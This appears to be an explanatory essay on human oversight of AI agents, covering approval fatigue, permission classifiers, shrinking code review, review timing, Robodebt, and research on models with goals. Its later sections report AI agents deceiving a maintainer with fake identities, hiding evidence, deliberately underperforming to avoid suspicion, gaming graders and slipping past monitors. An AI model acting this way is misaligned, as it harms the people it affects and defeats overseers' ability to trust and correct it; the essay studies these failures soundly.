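Each tester also saw only one kind of error, a command that was clearly dangerous whatever the project. Agents make subtler mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user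 might ask an agent to clean up a proposed change to the code without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

Users know what they agreed to, but the paid testers could not contribute this knowledge because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they wanted. A user's review might therefore add more to the classifier's than the figure of 0.6 percentage points suggests, at least for this kind of error. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed considerably more than 17%, partly because it did not check edits to files. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

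Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and the results support a change it wanted to make. It also cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But users may have chosen their mode according to the work they were doing. The flagged sessions also can't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

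By June 2026, many users had stopped answering prompts one by one. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of them. It attributes the problem to prompts that are too frequent and give too little information about what a command will do.

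### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are evidently willing to object. Plans are much less frequent than prompts, which may leave users with more attention for each one.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of edits also give users the most information, while most prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Developers can check a plan against what they want, which they know well, but they may lack the security knowledge needed to judge a command.

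Nor does a higher rejection rate have to mean closer attention. A plan contains many decisions, and one objection is enough to send it back. Suppose a developer objects to any single decision 3% of the time, the same rate as for commands. If a plan contains 16 decisions and the objections are independent, the developer will reject

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans. The whole gap could therefore arise without any difference in how carefully people read. Developers may also return a plan because they have changed their mind, which has little to do with catching errors.

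A researcher could separate these explanations by varying how many plans people see in a day, keeping the plans the same, and planting known errors in some of them. Without this test, we can conclude from the 39% that people do not approve everything by reflex, but not that they catch bad plans. An agent may also depart from a plan that the developer has read and approved.

### Twice the code and less human review

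Software companies also review finished code, usually as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague checks before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

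The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines these percentages with the growth in volume to give approximate counts for every 100 pull requests before the order.

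| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so their total attention grew, but more slowly than the work. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have examined it carefully.

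The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. If human review had been stopping many serious bugs and nothing had replaced it, that share should have risen. But AI reviewers may have caught those bugs, or the new code may have contained fewer. Counting reversals also misses security holes, outages that developers fix in other ways, and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

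Developers also scrutinized AI-written code, and the main problem was the number of AI-written pull requests. These received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same person in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in open-source code from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so it seems to come from a minority who submit many pull requests. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before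 developers had coding agents, and it later fell below 30%.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Rest may relieve a reviewer's fatigue, but it doesn't restore lost skill. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents cause both fatigue and loss of skill, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who supervises an agent writes less code, gets less practice at finding faults, and loses track of how the program works. The developer is then badly prepared to notice when the agent makes a rare and serious mistake. New developers may never acquire the skill.

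The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem can reinforce itself through training. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains an agent, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour plans that read smoothly over good ones. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on people's judgements.

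Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and requires the person to authorise each step while keeping track of a plan in progress. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill in people who review agents is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research in other fields, an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and developers' own accounts. Anthropic's study can't test the claim, because a fall within one session doesn't show what happens over a year. A better test would follow reviewers for many months, plant the same kinds of error throughout, and compare them with colleagues who regularly work without AI. Skill loss would probably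 matter most for subtle faults in code, since it takes little expertise to recognise a command that deletes a database.

### Spending a limited amount of attention

If reviewers' attention is limited, an organisation can plan how to use it. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as they plan output, by setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of what nobody has read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to review only the decisions that need human judgement, and letting them review related actions together.

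The gain depends on how well a person or system chooses what the reviewer sees. In the example at the start of this section, a developer with time for 30 careful checks caught 12% of dangerous commands. If a filter could place 90% of the dangerous commands among those 30, the same developer would catch 72% of them all and would never see the 10% that the filter missed.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and argues that asking a person about more actions can make a system less safe. The paper applies a model of a tiring reviewer to 125 agent actions. If ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

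max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

In the simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, but is right only half the time by the 50th and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. Sending this reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the 64% that an AI model rated riskiest let 42% through.

Turan simulated the reviewers in this study and chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. If people get steadily worse in a model, asking them less will tend to produce better results, so the study shows what would follow from such fatigue, not how much people tire. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is especially doubtful. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session, so preventing all their fatigue would have raised their catch rate by at most 12 percentage points, even late in the session.

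*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also assumes a level of fatigue, and concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. In its example, an agent splits a large payment into small ones. No prompt appears if the system asks for approval only for payments above a certain amount and sets no limit on the total.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous, adding 20 harmless imitations of dangerous commands to every 1,000 would make apparent dangers about 20 times as common, so reviewers would have more reason to expect them.

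Results from visual search are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also caused more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

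The rise in false alarms makes sense if the rarity of errors mainly affects how willing reviewers are to object. Planted errors would then make them more likely to reject good actions as well as bad ones. That may be worth it for commands that could destroy data, but it could slow routine work and lead developers to turn off the approval prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the scores to judge performance. If pay depended on the scores, reviewers might reject everything. Testers should therefore also plant harmless commands that look alarming, such as the deletion of old build files, which many of the game's players blocked.

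## Decision speed and the timing of review

A bail recommendation has no effect until a judge acts on it. But an agent can change files, run commands and send messages before anyone looks at its work, so a reviewer may recognise a mistake but be too late to stop it.

### Review before, during or after the work

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records. On its 40th action, the agent misreads its instructions and starts merging the records of different people who share a name. The table shows what a reviewer who spots the mistake can do about it.

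| When the person reviews | What the person can still prevent | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action (approval) | Every wrong merge | Nothing |
| While the agent works (monitoring) | Merges after the agent stops | Every wrong merge up to that point |
| When the agent has finished (inspection) | Later harm, such as bills sent to the wrong people | Every wrong merge |

Requiring approval prevents the most harm, but the agent has to wait for an answer each time, and frequent requests tire reviewers. Monitoring lets the agent keep working, but it depends on someone watching and being able to stop the agent.

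Reviewing finished work can be as good as approving each step in advance if the work has no effect until the review is over. An agent may make hundreds of edits in a separate copy of a program, but none of them reach customers until a developer accepts the pull request. Similarly, a risk score is calculated before the judge sees it and has no effect on the defendant until the judge acts. But the commands an agent runs while it works can take effect immediately. If one of them deletes a shared database, rejecting the pull request the next morning won't restore the data.

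### Actions completed before someone intervenes

The cost of a late review depends on how much the agent does in the meantime:

actions before intervention = action rate × delay

If an agent takes ten actions a minute and is stopped 30 minutes after its first wrong action, it takes about 300 actions in between. Those 30 minutes include the time a person takes to notice the problem and decide what to do. If someone checks every 30 minutes and mistakes start at random moments, the average wait until the next check is 15 minutes, or 150 actions. An agent that works twice as fast would take 300 actions in that time.

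The remaining harm depends more on whether someone can undo the actions. If all 300 actions are edits to files in a version control system, which keeps every earlier version, a developer can restore the project with one command. But if a single action sends customers' bank details to a stranger, stopping the agent a second later doesn't help.

Only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, according to a summary of Anthropic's research on agents by the software company Cosmic. This is an average over all kinds of work, and the rate may be quite different for an agent that has misunderstood its task. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, can also be exactly what the user wanted.

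A long delay in review can make an action irreversible. If a company keeps backups for a week, it can repair a wrong deletion on the sixth day but not on the eighth. Repairs also get harder once other people have relied on the mistake, for example by billing customers whose records were wrongly merged.

Slow decisions can do permanent harm too. A judge can reverse a detention order the next day, but the defendant has still spent the night in jail.

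### How long agents work alone

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

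The 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long agents run. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast as a skilled person would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours. It would also fail about half of such tasks, so a reviewer who looked only at the end would often find the whole run wasted.

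The horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the speed of improvement barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the newest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

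Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A long horizon is therefore a poor guide to how long a company can safely leave an agent alone.

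In practice, people have mostly left agents alone for much less time. In an Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 99.9% of Claude Code's uninterrupted turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, while METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, at nearly five hours. Anthropic concluded that agents could handle more autonomy than people gave them, but this compares the agent's running time with the time a human would need for the task. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which is not far from 42 minutes.

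Unattended runs have since become longer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports for Anthropic that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If an agent took ten actions a minute and used to stop every two minutes, a user who looked only when it stopped would go from 20 actions between looks to 180. Users can also watch without interrupting, so the ninefold figure doesn't measure how often they check. Auto mode replaces human approval with automated approval and leaves the user to monitor or inspect the work.

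Vorwerck describes an agent that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. At ten actions a minute, it would have completed 4,200 actions. Zhou could reject the pull requests in the morning, but could no longer prevent the actions the agent had taken to produce them.

Bail hearings are also fast. For *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin watched hearings in four Illinois counties in June 2022 and found that almost all took between four and six minutes. An agent at the same hypothetical rate would complete 40 to 60 actions in that time. A person who inspects an agent's overnight run can spend all day on it but, unlike the Illinois judges, can no longer stop a bad decision from taking effect.

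### Robodebt

Government programmes have also acted on decisions before reviewing them. Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the welfare department took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

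The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The yearly total is A$26,000, so the system assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, and the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

By late 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. That is about two a minute around the clock, a fifth of the rate in the agent example. Robodebt reached 526,000 people because it went on for so long. A delay of years at a modest rate can do far more damage than a delay of half an hour at a high rate, especially if each action is a demand for money.

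The scheme wasn't fully automatic throughout. BTW Media distinguishes a manual version in 2015, an online one from 2016, and later versions with more staff involvement. People kept a formal right to a review, but it was hard to use. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain the debt and, for certain periods, gave no contact number. The benefits agency also refused to review some debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. So review began only if the affected person noticed the error and had the documents to prove it.

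The government could reverse the debts themselves, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts. By then some people had taken out loans or emptied their retirement savings to pay. A court approved a further class action settlement as late as June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

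Systems other than frontier AI can also act before a person reviews their output, as Robodebt did. The institution using a system decides whether review comes first. A court could jail people automatically on the basis of a risk score, and a company can require an agent to get approval before every command.

But there is still a difference in what someone could have reviewed in advance, because Robodebt applied one rule over and over. The inquiry into the scheme called its automation "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anyone who tested the averaging rule on a few people with irregular work could have found the fault before the department sent any letters. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts that the public service's own checks should have stopped the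 scheme long before a court did.

An agent has no such rule for a reviewer to test. It chooses each action partly based on the previous result, so its 300 actions may include 300 different decisions that nobody could have listed beforehand. A person can approve the plan, but the plan may not mention the command that causes the damage. Speed therefore makes agents harder to review than an automated welfare scheme, even one that sends thousands of letters a week.

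### Choosing where a person must decide

If people can't approve every action and inspection comes too late for some of them, an organisation can require approval only where a mistake would be serious. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends this. It followed a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. In the companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people cannot approve each action as the chains of actions grow longer. They propose choosing defined points for human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Monitoring, inspection in batches and help from AI would cover the rest, and an agent that proved reliable would need fewer approvals over time.

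Singapore's guidance for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Some products already have similar checks. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some risky tasks.

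Some developers make a similar distinction in their own work. Zhou lets the agent work alone on code but checks its reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Both focus their checks on actions that are hard to undo. These accounts come from an article promoting auto mode, so they are evidence that some developers work this way, but not that working this way prevents accidents.

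Illinois courts now divide their time in a comparable way. A law that took effect in September 2023 abolished cash bail and limited the cases in which judges can jail people before trial. Stemen and Griffin found that hearings about release conditions remained short, while hearings where prosecutors sought detention lasted a median of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county. Before the reform, judges gave no reason for 49% to 88% of bond decisions. Afterwards, they always gave one when detention was at issue. The study did not test whether the longer hearings led to better decisions.

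The main objection to the Singapore proposal is that someone has to choose the right points for human review in advance. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible. A rule that flags 95% of the irreversible actions and 1% of the others will produce about 175 requests for approval instead of 10,000. It will also let four irreversible actions through without review, however careful the reviewer is.

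A rule applied to one action at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's warning that an incident may result from the order in which an agent uses its tools, even if no single step fails. For example, deleting an old backup is harmless while the original data exist, and overwriting the data is reversible while the backup exists, but an agent that does both destroys the data. Whether an action is reversible depends on what the agent has already done, so a fixed list of irreversible commands will always be incomplete.

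Some safeguards depend less on predicting which actions will be dangerous. A company can hold outgoing messages for an hour, or group an agent's actions so that a person can undo them together. It can also limit an agent to, say, 50 actions before someone checks its work, however fast the agent runs. This limit offers little protection if one of the 50 actions is irreversible, so the company would still need to require approval for the dangerous actions it can foresee.

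Nobody has yet shown how well the combination works. Bengio and colleagues base their principles largely on similar practices that companies and regulators have arrived at, and they call for research on which practices work in real use. Their advice covers only agents that malfunction or that people hijack or misuse. An agent that pursued its own goals could learn which actions trigger a request for approval and look for ways to reach those goals without them.

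## When the reviewed system may have goals of its own

The Kentucky formula contained no information about judges. It added 7 points if a defendant was charged while another case was pending, whichever judge was on the telephone. Some of its errors may have been ones that a particular judge tended to miss, but only by coincidence. When a judge got better at noticing one kind of error, the other kinds did not become more common as a result.

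The people around a risk score can still act strategically. A company that sells a score can choose which data it uses to report the score's accuracy. A loan applicant can pay off a credit card the week before applying. A Spanish police officer who wants a woman to have more protection can mark doubtful items as present in VioGén. A reviewer who knows about these incentives can look for their effects, and the formula stays the same during the review.

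A frontier model has learned a lot about how people check work, from its training text and from ratings of its outputs. Its errors can therefore depend on what a reviewer is likely to miss. If they do, review can fail even when the reviewer is skilled and alert and has plenty of time.

### Three explanations for one false report

Suppose a coding agent reports that its login fix passes every test when one failed. The agent may have run the wrong tests, which would be an honest error. Its training may have rewarded reports of success because people liked them, so it now writes them too readily. Or it may have registered the failure and left it out so the developer would approve the fix, which would be deliberate deception in pursuit of a goal. The goal could simply be to finish the assigned task, so it need not be sinister or even the model's own.

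The developer reads the same sentence in all three cases. Telling them apart takes evidence about many errors, or an experiment.

| Explanation | Which way the errors lean | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No particular way | The agent corrects itself once it has the missing information |
| Training to win approval | Towards what raters liked | The errors become more common as this training continues, and rarer if training rewards accuracy instead |
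| Deliberate deception | Towards the goal | The agent had the correct information, and reports truthfully when the truth would not get in its way |

These explanations can overlap. A model trained for approval may only have picked up habits, such as a confident tone, and such habits are enough to explain the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found. But training could also produce a model that works out what its judge will approve of and aims for that. Such a model would have a reason to deceive the judge whenever the judge is easy to fool.

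A useful experiment is to change what the model believes about its judge while keeping the task the same. Behaviour aimed at the judge should then change, unlike an honest error or a fixed habit.

### The same reviewer with a lower catch rate

Imagine that reviewers catch 70% of obvious errors, such as a program that crashes, and 10% of hidden ones, such as a program that slowly corrupts old records. If *h* is the share of errors that are hidden, then

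catch rate = 0.7 × (1 − *h*) + 0.1 × *h*

If the two kinds are equally common, reviewers catch 40% of all errors. If 90% are hidden because hidden errors tend to pass review, reviewers catch only 16%, even though they are no worse at catching either kind.

The hidden share of errors could rise to 90% in two ways. First, training could remove the errors reviewers catch. If each round removes 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, two rounds are enough. Second, an agent could switch from obvious errors to hidden ones without making fewer errors overall. The table shows both cases, starting with 1,000 errors.

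| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Caught | Catch rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 400 | 40% | 600 |
| Training has removed errors that reviewers catch | 45 | 405 | 72 | 16% | 378 |
| The agent has switched to errors that reviewers miss | 100 | 900 | 160 | 16% | 840 |

The catch rate falls to 16% in both cases, but the number of missed errors falls by 37% in one and rises by 40% in the other. A company that knew only the catch rate could not tell whether it had become safer.

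Seeded errors would not reveal the change. If a tester keeps planting equal numbers of obvious and hidden errors, the measured catch rate stays at 40% while the real rate drops to 16%. This is less of a problem with a risk score, because the mix of its errors changes only if the formula changes or different people come before the court.

Airport security officers face opponents who choose hiding places that officers are likely to miss. Officers' scores on planted threats still predicted how well they did against testers who smuggled real items. This is encouraging evidence that planted threats can identify the better officers, but it doesn't show that officers catch the same share of a clever smuggler's items as of the planted ones.

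A tester can learn more by reporting the catch rate for each kind of error separately. In the example, no mix of the two kinds could bring the overall catch rate below 10%. This minimum applies only to kinds of error the tester thought of, so it would also help to have a person or another AI model search for errors that reviewers miss, which the tester could then plant.

### Models that side with the grader

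During training, an automated process called a grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please it behaves identically to a model that does what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader also covers a monitor that checks the model after release.

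The researchers, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

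Højmark and colleagues did this with snapshots from an early and a late stage of one training run of o3, an older OpenAI model.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was honest mainly when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A model with a fixed habit would have broken its promise equally often in both conditions. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leaders preferred honesty in the condition where the grader rewarded finishing the task.

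The same thing happened with trivial choices, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, the model's choices changed much less during training. It is therefore unlikely that later snapshots had just become more sensitive to any document they read.

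These snapshots had received no safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used, and all the tests involved coding. The experiment separates approval-seeking from honest error, but it can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that pleased its grader only to deceive its developers into leaving it unchanged would produce the same results.

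Højmark and colleagues also describe a case reported by Anthropic that comes closer to deception. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Finding the mistakes would have reassured a reviewer.

### An agent that tried to deceive a reviewer

The clearest case outside a laboratory comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, it ran agents on a cybersecurity challenge that required them to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

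Seven models took part, but nearly all the runs with unsanctioned actions used one of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its Mythos 5 model, or 21%. The only other one was among the 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found none in the 44 runs that used the other five models.

In the most serious run, an agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and tried to trick a maintainer into accepting it, partly by posing as other people. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

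The maintainer had much the same job as any developer who reviews a pull request, but the agent that wrote the change was also manipulating the evidence. Several comments in favour of a change are normally a reason to trust it more, but they add no independent support if the same agent wrote them all. People who review risk scores don't face this problem, because a score can be wrong about a defendant but can't create false evidence to support itself.

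AISI gives several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. In a number of runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also overstepped in some runs with sound instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

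Human review stopped the harmful change, but it did not alert AISI. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

### Whether the agent made an honest mistake

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If it was simply misinformed, this was an honest error about who was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which something similar may have happened. In those tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

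*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study done for AISI, tested this explanation. If the agent had only lacked information, supplying it should have stopped the agent. The researchers took the record of the most serious run up to just before the agent submitted its harmful change. To the agent's summary of its own work, they added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the agent continue in a simulation where it could do no damage.

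With about four correct statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued in every sample, even with 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, in which case continuing would have been acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

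Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think it was probably aimed at completing the assigned task. They suspect it came from training that favours finishing tasks, but they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their evidence comes from simulations and from what the models wrote about themselves.

All three explanations may be partly right. The agent deceived the maintainer by giving false information to win approval. It may also have been wrong about whether the maintainer was part of the exercise, and training may have made that mistake more likely. The maintainer had to reject the change whatever the explanation. But preventing the next attempt requires knowing the cause, because better information would fix an honest error, and it had no effect here.

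A person who reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent could miss a case like this. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that went ahead with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also report that Anthropic thinks one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning also left fewer signs of intent for a reader to find.

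### What a clean test result can show

AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and Anthropic's newer models in 1% or fewer.

The newer models may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning about whether the task was a test of its behaviour, a much lower share than for Anthropic's later models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked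 more readily than it would have attacked real people.

A small amount of misbehaviour in tests is therefore compatible with a lot of it in real work. If an agent misbehaves in 30% of the tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

An auditor of a risk score doesn't have this difficulty, because anyone who enters the facts of an old case into the Kentucky checklist will get the same total as on the day of the hearing.

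Google reports a better result for a recent model. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that gave it the opportunity, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how Google DeepMind runs such tests. Some take place in simulated workplaces, and others are traps built on the company's real research code, which should make them harder for a model to recognise as tests.

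Argon's result is evidence against frequent sabotage, because such tests can detect misbehavior. *Gram* (2026), which covers the simulated tests, found that earlier Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios. But even 300 independent tests without any sabotage can't rule out a true rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. An agent that sabotages 1% of its tasks could do a lot of damage if it carries out thousands a day.

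Looking inside a model has a similar limitation. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic that such work can "*demonstrate* misalignment", meaning that a model does not reliably act as its developers intend, but he says that "failure to do so tells us little". We learn more than a little from a long series of realistic behavioural tests, provided that the model can't recognise them as tests.

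Anthropic has made the most thorough public argument that the danger is low, claiming that as of July 2026 there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

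METR's review is limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

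If the main protection is that models are not yet capable enough, it will weaken as they improve. A catch rate measured against a model that deceives clumsily could greatly overstate how often the same reviewers, doing the same kind of work, would catch its successor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the existing tests.

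### Whether "goals" is the right word

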